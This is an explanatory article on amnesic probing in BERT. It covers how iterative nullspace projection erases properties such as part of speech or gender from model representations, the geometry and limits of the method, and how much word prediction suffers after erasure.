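# Amnesic probing and the quality of iterative nullspace projection

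## What amnesic probing tests

Amnesic probing tests whether a language model uses a particular kind of information when it predicts words. A researcher chooses a property of words, such as part of speech (noun, verb, preposition and so on), removes it from the model's internal vectors, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and applied it to BERT, a language model from Google. They developed it because an older technique, probing, can show that a model's vectors contain some information but not that the model uses it.

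### Representations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every list using those of the surrounding tokens. A representation is the list for one token at one layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so each of its representations can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 axes.

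Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by masked language modelling. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced a chosen token with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. To predict a token, BERT converts the last layer's representation into a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Amnesic probing experiments run BERT both in a masked setting, where the input hides the word that BERT must predict, and in a non-masked setting, where the word is visible and therefore far easier to predict.

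This training involved no grammatical labels. To test whether the representations still encode part of speech, a researcher trains a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the representations. BERT stays fixed while the probe is trained. A linear probe computes one score per class, Wh + b, where h is the representation, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a list of constants. It picks the class with the highest score.

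Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In the corpora that Elazar and colleagues used, this baseline is 13% for fine-grained part-of-speech tags and 86% for named-entity labels, since most words are not part of a name. An accuracy of 90% is therefore a strong result for part of speech but a modest one for named entities.

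### Decodable information and used information

A property is decodable when a probe beats the majority baseline. It is used when the model's later computation depends on it to produce the output. Decodable information can go unused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

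Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find a property in a network even when that property could not help with the training task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not separate the answers. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, with a baseline of 50%. The probe scored 82.8% on one network and 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the baseline. In an artificial version of the task, a probe detected the letter "c" in strings well above chance, even though the researchers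 had placed it at random.

Sometimes a probe's accuracy comes largely from what the probe itself learns in training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these tags from the representations of ELMo, another language model. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on the arbitrary tags and 97.2% on real parts of speech. A probe with one hidden layer of artificial neurons reached 92.8% and 97.3%. ELMo has no reason to use random tags, but its representations identify the word, and the probe can memorise each word's tag. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise, which is one reason to prefer them.

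High accuracy also doesn't show which property a probe has picked up. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to tell whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Probes with statistically equivalent accuracy differed widely in what changed their scores. For one language model, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between a good and a bad service review.

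These findings leave open whether BERT uses part of speech, because a probe cannot settle the question. Answering it requires changing the representation and observing the output. The result can be surprising. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a small language model with a decodable signal for repeated words, a plausible cause of some of the model's wrong predictions. Subtracting the signal lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.230 at the largest dose.

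### Projecting a property out

The editing step rests on a little geometry. A direction is an arrow in the space of representations, and a subspace is everything reachable by adding up multiples of some set of directions: a line for one direction, a plane for two independent ones. The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a subspace is the closest vector in that subspace. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compare it to a shadow. Subtracting the shadow that a representation h casts on a direction w gives

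h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Take h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then h·w = 3 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). A probe that scored words by their dot product with w now gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It gets 0 for every other word as well, and can no longer tell any of them apart.

A probe with 45 classes has a weight matrix W with 45 rows instead of one. The vectors h for which Wh = 0 make up the nullspace of W, and the probe returns the same scores for all of them. Projecting the representations onto the nullspace therefore removes everything this probe relied on. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) note in *Null It Out* that the orthogonal projection disturbs distances less than any other projection onto that space.

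An eraser is any function that edits representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a property from them. Disabling one probe is not enough, because a new probe may still predict the property from other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues call a property linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it better than by guessing the majority class. Toward this goal, their eraser, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a new probe and projects out its directions. Elazar and colleagues built amnesic probing on INLP.

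### What the inference needs

Elazar and colleagues divide the model into an encoder, which turns an input x into a representation h(x), and a classifier c, which turns the representation into a prediction c(h(x)). In the simplest case, the encoder is the whole stack of layers and the classifier is the word-prediction step at the top, but the model can also be split at a lower layer. The test replaces h(x) with its edited version, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and compares the outputs before and after the edit.

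One measure of the change is the accuracy of word prediction. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. "Dog" is still the top guess, so accuracy has not moved, but the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

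The argument is then short. Remove the property. If prediction gets worse, conclude that the model was using the property; if prediction holds up, conclude that the property contributed little. Everything depends on what the edit did, and Elazar and colleagues name two requirements: completeness, meaning that the property is entirely gone, and selectivity, meaning that the rest of the representation is intact. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones.)

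A drop in performance is hard to interpret without selectivity, because many kinds of damage to a representation can hurt word prediction and properties are often correlated. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its syntactic function. An eraser aimed at syntactic function may therefore remove position too. If the model was relying on position, accuracy will fall and the drop will be wrongly attributed to syntactic function.

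A null result shows that a model does not use a property only if the projection removed every copy of that property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a vector of two numbers. Suppose the representation holds a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y). A model that reads the second copy behaves exactly as before, so a researcher who sees no drop wrongly concludes that the model does not use the property. Jiang also found this problem in a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Removing the probe's single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing the whole subspace that INLP found eliminated almost all of the accuracy.

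The two-number example also applies to drops in accuracy. If the model uses the first copy and the edit removes it, accuracy collapses even though the property is still available in the second. Jiang concludes that such a drop cannot show that the model needed the property, which seems right. The drop can still show that the model was using the copy it lost, as long as the edit removed nothing else.

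Even when a property has been removed completely, unchanged performance does not prove that the model never used it. Barez and colleagues point out that redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. Ravichander and colleagues say that a model which keeps its accuracy without a property does not need it. These positions are compatible, since a model can use a property when it is available and still perform as well without it.

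How far real erasers meet the two requirements is an empirical matter, and Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned both into scores between 0 and 1. They train separate validation probes on data that played no part in fitting the eraser. For a property with k possible values, completeness is

1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ

where δ is the distance between the validation probe's probabilities after removal and an even spread over the k values (half the sum of the absolute differences). If the probe still gives 80% to "singular" and 20% to "plural", δ is 0.3 and completeness is only 0.4. Selectivity starts at 1 and falls as the edit shifts the validation probes' probabilities for other properties. Canby and colleagues tried several methods on BERT, using sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, and found that each traded completeness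 against selectivity. Methods that remove a property were also far less reliable than methods that swap its value, for instance from singular to plural. That is a serious finding for amnesic probing, which depends on removal.

### The steps of a full test

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues set out the procedure in an order that puts a check on the eraser before any claim about behaviour:

1. Probe. Train a linear probe on the intact representations and compare it with the majority baseline. Elazar and colleagues would stop here if the probe does no better, because the model cannot use what is not there. Barez and colleagues add a caution: low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple to find the property.

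2. Remove. Fit an eraser on representations with known labels and apply it to the representations under test.

3. Probe again. Train a new probe on the edited representations and check that it falls to about the majority baseline.

4. Measure the task. Pass the edited representations through the rest of the model, and record the accuracy of word prediction and the KL divergence from the original predictions.

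5. Run the controls. The random-direction control removes as many randomly chosen directions as the eraser removed. If it does as much damage, the test has given no evidence that the model uses the property. The restored-label control (the "selectivity control" in the literature) hands the true labels back and retrains the output layer. If performance returns, the loss of the property is enough to account for the damage.

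The second round of probing is easy to skip or do badly. Elazar and colleagues reported in one sentence, without figures, that accuracy had dropped to the majority level, while Dobrzeniecka and colleagues made the check a separate step and published the numbers. The check also requires a new probe, trained on the edited representations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) projected out subspaces meant to capture which of eleven languages a maths problem was in. In three of the four models they studied, the accuracy of a probe trained before the edit fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers they singled out, as if the language information had been removed. Probes retrained on the edited representations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

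## Removing a property by iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) retrains probes as part of the removal. Ravfogel and colleagues designed it to stop classifiers from basing sensitive decisions, such as hiring, on traces of gender or race in a text's representation. INLP is still widely used. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either of two newer erasers, mean projection and LEACE.

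### The algorithm

INLP takes a set of representations with known labels and returns a single matrix P. Multiplying any representation x by P gives the edited version, Px. The procedure runs in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from the representations.

2. Compute the projection onto the nullspace of W and apply it to every representation, so that WPx = 0 for all of them.

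3. Train a new probe on the projected representations. If it beats the majority baseline, return to step 2 with the new probe's weights. Otherwise stop, and return one projection that combines all the rounds.

For a property with two values, W is a single row w, and the projection is the subtraction from the previous section written as a matrix: P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix. For more values, the rows of W span a subspace called the row space. If the rows of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, then Q = UᵀU projects onto the row space, and P = I − Q removes it. The old probe then computes WPx + b = b for every word, so only its constants are left.

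The new probe in step 3 trains on data with the earlier directions already removed, so it has to find other directions that predict the property, if there are any.

### Why one round is rarely enough

An invented example shows how information survives the first round. Let z be the property and e an unrelated signal. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The representation is h = (z + e, e).

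A probe can recover z perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which means using the direction w = (1, −1). This is also the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Since h·w = z and w·w = 2, the projection gives

h′ = (z + e, e) − (z/2)(1, −1) = (e + z/2, e + z/2)

| z | e | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
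| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

The old probe now scores every point as 0. But a new probe that outputs +1 when the first number is above 1, and −1 otherwise, gets three of the four cases right, or 75%, against a baseline of 50%. The property is not yet linearly guarded, so a second round runs. All four points lie on the diagonal, so the only direction left to remove is (1, 1), and removing it turns every point into the zero vector. This also removes the unrelated signal e, which could still be read perfectly after round 1 from the sign of either number.

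The problem began with the first direction, because the probe had to give weight to the second number, which contains nothing about z, to cancel e out of the first. The best direction for predicting a property is not necessarily the best one to remove. In this example, removing one well-chosen direction would have been enough.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give a geometric account of the same problem for support vector machines (SVMs), the type of probe that Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used. An SVM places its boundary where the gap between two classes is widest. When a boundary can separate the classes completely, only the points on the outside of each class determine its position. Projecting along the SVM's direction closes the gap, which guarantees only that any linear classifier will make at least one mistake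 afterwards. If most of the interior points sit far from the boundary, the two classes can remain largely separate after the projection, and a new probe will do well. The example above shows this minimum, with one mistake among four points.

Ravfogel and colleagues think several rounds are needed for a different reason, which is that a space with hundreds of dimensions often has many directions that each capture part of a property, and one probe finds only some of them. Both explanations can hold for the same data. But under theirs, the directions from later rounds belong to the property, while under the first, they may be there only because an earlier direction was badly aimed.

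### Combining the rounds

Multiplying the projections from n rounds into a single matrix generally fails to remove all n directions, because removing a second direction can restore part of the first. In two dimensions, for example, removing (1, 0) turns (x, y) into (0, y). Removing (1, 1) next turns (0, y) into (−y/2, y/2). The first coordinate is no longer zero, so a probe can use it to predict the property again.

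Perpendicular directions don't interfere in this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP's directions are perpendicular under certain conditions. The proof covers properties with two values and assumes that the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is convex, or bowl-shaped with no false minima. It also assumes that the second probe's weights start at zero and are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them a little after each example. For a linear probe, each adjustment is a multiple of the input vector, so the second probe's weights w₂ are a sum of multiples of its inputs. Those inputs have already lost their component along w₁, so they are all perpendicular to w₁, and therefore w₂ is too.

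It follows that the order of the projections doesn't matter. If Q₁ and Q₂ project onto the two directions, then Q₁Q₂ = 0 and

(I − Q₁)(I − Q₂) = I − Q₁ − Q₂ + Q₁Q₂ = I − Q₁ − Q₂

Multiplying in the other order gives the same result. The product is a projection onto the vectors that lie in both nullspaces, and the argument extends to any number of rounds.

In practice a probe may start from other weights, and small rounding errors accumulate as the matrices multiply. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore avoid the multiplication in their implementation. They keep the row-space projection Qᵢ of every probe and rely on an identity from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel:

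N(W₁) ∩ … ∩ N(Wₙ) = N(Q₁ + … + Qₙ)

where N stands for the nullspace and ∩ for what the spaces have in common. The identity is easy to check. If (Q₁ + … + Qₙ)x = 0, then multiplying by xᵀ gives ‖Q₁x‖² + … + ‖Qₙx‖² = 0. Squares cannot cancel one another, so each term is zero and x has no component in any of the row spaces. In every round the program adds the new Qᵢ to the sum and computes P afresh as the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of that sum. This disables all the earlier probes at once, whether or not their directions are perpendicular.

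Ravfogel and colleagues also bound how much one round can change the distances between vectors. If w has length 1, removing it changes the distance between any two vectors x and x′ by at most |x·w − x′·w|, the difference between their components along w. Two words with the same component along a gender direction therefore stay exactly as far apart as before. But the bound applies to one direction at a time, and the changes add up over the rounds. In the two-signal example, all four points are in the same place after the second round.

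### Choices left to the user

The algorithm leaves open which linear classifier to train, when to stop, and which examples to train on. All three affect what INLP removes.

Most published uses train SVMs, but Ravfogel and colleagues also used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. An SVM has a setting that determines how heavily it penalises misclassified points relative to the width of the gap between classes. Changing this setting can change the direction it finds, which can then affect every later round.

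Studies differ in when they stop INLP. Elazar and colleagues trained SVMs until the latest one scored within one percentage point of the majority baseline on held-out data. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, also used SVMs and stopped once they consistently performed at the baseline. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which examines memorisation in reasoning tasks, stopped when accuracy fell below a fixed limit of 10%, and needed at most three rounds. A fixed limit works only if the property's baseline is below it. Always guessing the most common named-entity label scores 86%, for example, so INLP would never bring accuracy below 10% on the same data.

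A rule based on the probe's accuracy can also end the procedure too early. In the two-signal example, logistic regression trained on the data from round 1 would place its boundary at zero, because the four points are symmetric around zero, and would classify two of the four correctly. A user who saw this 50% accuracy would conclude that z had been removed and stop, even though a linear classifier with a different boundary still reaches 75%. The trained probe's failure is evidence of linear guarding, but linear guarding requires every linear classifier to fail, including those that ordinary training does not find.

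Some users fix the number of rounds in advance or choose it by its effect on the task. Ravfogel and colleagues removed information about authors' race from a system that classified the sentiment of tweets. In the setting where race and sentiment were most strongly correlated, accuracy fell little during the first 180 rounds, while the difference in error rates between the groups shrank considerably. After that, both fell more steeply. The researchers suggest that users decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose and choose the number of rounds accordingly. This is sensible when the goal is fairness, but it would be circular in amnesic probing, which is meant to measure that loss.

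A property can be linearly guarded across a whole dataset and still be predictable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unpredictable across biographies from many professions but predictable within the nurses' biographies. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of the main task, such as one profession.

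### How many directions INLP removes

A probe for a property with k labels has k rows of weights, and each round of INLP removes the whole row space, which is up to k directions. This is slightly more than is needed to disable the probe. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores equally and leaves the predicted label unchanged, so the prediction depends only on the differences between rows, which span at most k − 1 directions.

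The number of removed directions grows quickly for properties with many labels. Elazar and colleagues removed syntactic dependency, which has 41 labels for a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. In the masked setting, they ran INLP for 20 rounds and report 20 × 41 = 820 removed directions. BERT-base representations have only 768 dimensions and cannot contain 820 independent directions, so the figure is a nominal count of rows.

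Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the procedure and measured how much of the space it removed, using the rank of the representations (the number of independent directions needed to build all of them). Before removal, the rank was 760 in the masked setting and 739 in the non-masked one. The table gives the nominal counts of directions from both experiments, with the implied number of rounds (directions divided by labels) in brackets.

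| Property | Labels | Directions, Elazar and colleagues | Directions, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | Rank lost, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, masked | 41 | 820 (20) | 738 (18) | 425 |
| Fine part of speech, masked | 45 | 675 (15) | 900 (20) | 440 |
| Coarse part of speech, masked | 12 | 240 (20) | 240 (20) | 210 |
| Dependency, non-masked | 41 | 738 (18) | 779 (19) | 629 |
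| Fine part of speech, non-masked | 45 | 585 (13) | 765 (17) | 617 |
| Coarse part of speech, non-masked | 12 | 264 (22) | 240 (20) | 198 |

A round can lower the rank by less than the number of labels, although Elazar and colleagues state that each round lowers it by the full number. In the masked setting, removing 900 nominal directions for fine-grained part of speech lowered the rank by only 440. One reason for such gaps is that some rows of a probe can be combinations of others, in which case the round removes fewer directions than there are labels. A larger nominal count doesn't always mean a larger loss, since removing 765 nominal directions in the non-masked setting lowered the rank by more than removing 900 did in the masked one.

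The true losses are still very large. Removing fine-grained part of speech from the non-masked representations left a rank of 122 out of 739. BERT probably does not use five-sixths of its space to distinguish 45 kinds of word.

The number of rounds also varies between runs. For fine-grained part of speech in the non-masked setting, INLP took 13 rounds in the original experiment and 17 in the repetition. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute these differences to chance factors in training, such as the probes' starting weights. Two researchers using the same model and data can therefore end up testing representations of quite different rank.

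### Removing gender from GloVe vectors

The experiment that introduced INLP used GloVe, a set of word vectors that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The accompanying code, *nullspace projection*, works with vectors of 300 numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues kept the 150,000 most common words and subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest along this direction as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest the opposite way as female-biased, and added 7,500 neutral words with almost no component along it. They set aside 30% of the words for testing, trained SVMs to tell the three groups apart, and ran INLP for 35 rounds.

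Before the removal, a linear SVM distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards it scored 49.3%, about what a coin toss would give. (A small neural network still reached 85.0%, since INLP removes only what linear classifiers can use.)

The labels in this experiment came from a single direction, but removing that direction was not enough to stop a probe from recovering them. Ravfogel and Elazar's blog post *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)* reports that accuracy was still 98.7% after removing three hand-picked directions: "he" minus "she", "John" minus "Mary" and "father" minus "mother". Removing only the first direction that INLP learned lowered it to 86%. In the original paper, ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7%. This is good evidence that removing learned directions eliminates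 more of the predictable information than removing directions chosen by intuition. Words that differ along the "he" minus "she" axis also differ in many other respects, and a probe can use any of them to recover the label.

From results like these, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies a subspace spanned by "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". The upper end of that range fits their biography experiment, which used 300 SVMs to remove gender from BERT's representations. To interpret some of the learned directions, Ravfogel and Elazar listed the words closest to each of the first 15 in a version of the experiment that used word vectors. The first direction appeared to capture gendered pronouns, and the third captured first names and other gendered words. Others were harder to interpret. One association linked male biographies with "manufacturer", "specifications" and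 "addressing", and Ravfogel and Elazar could not say whether it reflected a real difference between the biographies or an accident of the data.

The number of directions that INLP removes is weak evidence for how many the property occupies, because INLP may need extra rounds to make up for poorly chosen directions in earlier ones. The number of rounds needed on GloVe is also uncertain. Ravfogel and Elazar write that accuracy reached chance only after 35 directions. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment, a three-way probe's accuracy was down to 34.9% after 12 rounds, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and a two-way probe's was down to 50.5% after 14. By that measure, more than half of the original 35 rounds had almost nothing left to remove. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on GloVe was still above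 chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. But they revised the earlier conclusion about how many directions gender occupies, because a different eraser brought linear accuracy down to almost 50% by removing a single direction.

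## Measuring the damage to word prediction in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran the first amnesic probing experiments on BERT-base-uncased, the version of BERT-base that ignores capitalization. They tested six properties. Three came from the English UD Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, and were syntactic dependency, fine-grained part of speech and coarse part of speech. The other three came from the OntoNotes collection and were a word's named-entity label (one of 19), whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, they trained the probes on 100,000 randomly chosen tokens.

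The main amnesic probing experiments edited the output of BERT's last layer and passed it straight to the word-prediction step, so the results show only what that step depends on. If BERT uses a property at layer 5 but no longer needs it by the last layer, removing it there will not damage word prediction.

### When the word is visible

In the non-masked setting, the word to predict is already in the input, so predicting it means reproducing it. BERT can do this because Devlin and colleagues left some of the tokens chosen for prediction unchanged during training and replaced an equal number with random tokens. When a chosen position showed an ordinary word instead of a mask, that word was therefore correct about half the time. BERT had to learn to copy words that fit the sentence and replace words that don't, which may be why its accuracy on visible words is 94% and not 100%.

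This setting matters because probing studies and most applications of BERT use representations of visible words. The table gives the results, with accuracies in percent.

| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 8.53 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.63 |
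| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 3.21 |
| Named entities | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 1.24 |
| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 0.01 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 0.01 |

BERT could rarely reproduce a word from its input after dependency labels or fine-grained part of speech were removed. Removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy by about a third, and removing named-entity labels lowered it by 11 points. Removing phrase boundaries raised accuracy very slightly.

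For scale, if BERT were almost certain of the visible word before the edit and afterwards spread its probability evenly over all 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the KL divergence would be about 10.3, using natural logarithms. Removing dependency labels gave 8.53, which is not far from that, while removing either phrase boundary barely changed BERT's probabilities.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named-entity labels are important for word prediction, because removing each one did more damage than removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later failed to reproduce this for fine-grained part of speech. Elazar and colleagues also concluded that phrase boundaries are unimportant at the end of the model and even do slight harm there. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them.

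The large drops are hard to interpret because a visible word usually reveals its own part of speech. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that 89% of part-of-speech tags could be predicted correctly from BERT's input vectors, before any layer had taken the context into account. Erasing every linear trace of part of speech must therefore also erase some of the information that distinguishes "the" from "dog", which BERT needs to reproduce the word. The drop may show that BERT lost this information, not that it relies on grammar to choose a word.

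### When the word is hidden

The masked setting is a better test of whether BERT uses a property to predict a word from its context. Devlin and colleagues also trained the model mainly on predicting masked words. Elazar and colleagues replaced one word at a time with the mask symbol and edited the representation at that position. Even without an edit, BERT predicts the hidden word correctly only about 57% of the time.

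| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 71.19 | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 7.77 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32 | 675 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 7.26 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40 | 240 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 3.36 |
| Named entities | 90.68 | 95 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 1.39 |
| Phrase start | 85.53 | 35 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 0.06 |
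| Phrase end | 83.21 | 52 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 0.13 |

The dependency result in this table is uninformative because, as Elazar and colleagues note, the procedure removed all information from these representations. Removing the same number of random directions gave exactly the same accuracy and divergence. Since the representations no longer differ between positions, BERT must predict the same token everywhere. The remaining 4.67% accuracy is presumably how often that token is correct.

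Coarse part of speech is a more useful case, because INLP removed far fewer directions and the random-direction control lowered accuracy by only about two points. INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, roughly two-fifths of the original. This is the best evidence in the original experiments that BERT uses part of speech to predict words from context.

Removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, whereas it had raised accuracy slightly when the words were visible. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they only weakly support the idea that phrase boundaries harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues advise against comparing results across the two settings, because INLP removed a different number of directions in each and they did not control for this.

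### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

The most widely relevant claim in *Amnesic Probing* is that a probe's accuracy is not correlated with the importance of the property it detects. Elazar and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the six properties in the non-masked setting, the correlation between probe accuracy and word-prediction accuracy after removal was about 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. (The paper prints the correlation as 8.5, which must be in hundredths.) Using the size of the drop in word-prediction accuracy instead changes only the sign of the correlation.

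Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relationship. With six points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship would probably go undetected. The six properties are also not independent, since two are versions of part of speech and two mark the start and end of the same phrases.

The result also depends heavily on dependency labels, which had the lowest probe accuracy and the largest drop. Without them, the correlation between probe accuracy and the size of the drop is 0.6 for the remaining five properties. Raw accuracy is also a questionable measure of how well a probe did, because the majority baselines range from 11% to 86%. After ranking the properties by how far each probe beat its baseline, the correlation with the drop becomes 0.77. That is still not significant with six points, but it does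 not suggest that the two are unrelated.

A property can be easy to decode and still matter little to the final step of prediction, and individual properties show this more clearly than the correlation does. Probes beat the baseline by about 25 points on both the start and end of phrases, yet removing this information had almost no effect on prediction. For named entities, the probe beat its baseline by only 7 points, but removing the property lowered prediction accuracy by 11 points.

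*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a larger comparison using a different method, reached a similar conclusion. It used probes that reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's representations. The probes' accuracy did not convincingly predict how well the models did on pairs of sentences that test grammatical knowledge.

Elazar and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the properties by the damage their removal does, because INLP removes a different share of the representation for each one. Removing dependency labels does the most damage, but this does not show that BERT relies on them most. In their tables for both settings, the six properties fall in the same order by lost accuracy as by number of directions removed. The random-direction control can help to show whether a given property matters at all, but it does not make the damage comparable across properties when the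 number of directions removed differs so much.

### Which words suffer

The drop for coarse part of speech averages 24 points but varies widely between kinds of words. Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked result by the part of speech of the hidden word. In a narrower experiment, they also removed only the distinction between one label and all the others, such as noun versus everything else. They used 60 rounds of INLP per label and measured accuracy over all words, which was 56.98% before removal. The last column of the table gives the resulting drop in accuracy.

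| Part of speech of hidden word | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing coarse part of speech | Points lost | Points lost over all words after removing this label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40 | 18.74 | 77.66 | 1.72 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 4.28 | 73.73 | 2.69 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 16.64 | 65.66 | 5.94 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 33.23 | 37.06 | 2.02 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 37.86 | 35.93 | 3.58 |
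| Punctuation | 80.71 | 47.03 | 33.68 | 3.86 |
| Other | 70.59 | 52.94 | 17.65 | not tested |
| Adverb | 39.84 | 23.71 | 16.14 | 1.34 |
| Adjective | 46.41 | 34.56 | 11.85 | 1.03 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 34.99 | 11.73 | 1.38 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 34.26 | 8.65 | 1.19 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 33.41 | 6.91 | 1.10 |

BERT recovered hidden determiners (words such as "the" and "a") about twice as often as nouns before the removal, but only half as often as nouns afterwards. It recovered almost no conjunctions (such as "and") after the removal, while nouns, verbs and numerals kept at least three-quarters of their original accuracy. The size of each class probably explains the difference. English has few conjunctions and determiners, so knowing that a hidden word belongs to one of those classes leaves few candidates. If the word is a noun, there are still thousands, and BERT has to choose by meaning.

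Results from ordinary probing fit this account. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports that nouns and adjectives become harder to identify in BERT's later layers, and suggests that meaning matters more than part of speech for the final prediction. If the top layer already encodes these classes less clearly, an erasure method has less information to remove.

After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a" in sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected. They also ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982, almost a third, afterwards. One would expect these errors from a model that has lost information about what kind of word belongs in the gap,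 so they support the conclusion about part of speech more directly than the fall in accuracy does.

The single-label experiment partly avoids the problem of unequal removal, since every label went through the same number of rounds. Determiners, punctuation and adpositions (words such as "of" and "in") again ranked as the most important. The losses for nouns, numerals and adjectives were barely larger than those from removing random directions, which were up to 0.92 points. Particles rank much lower here than in the breakdown by word, probably because they are rare and this experiment averages over all words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later found that newer erasers also caused the largest losses for function words as a group.

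### Which layers matter

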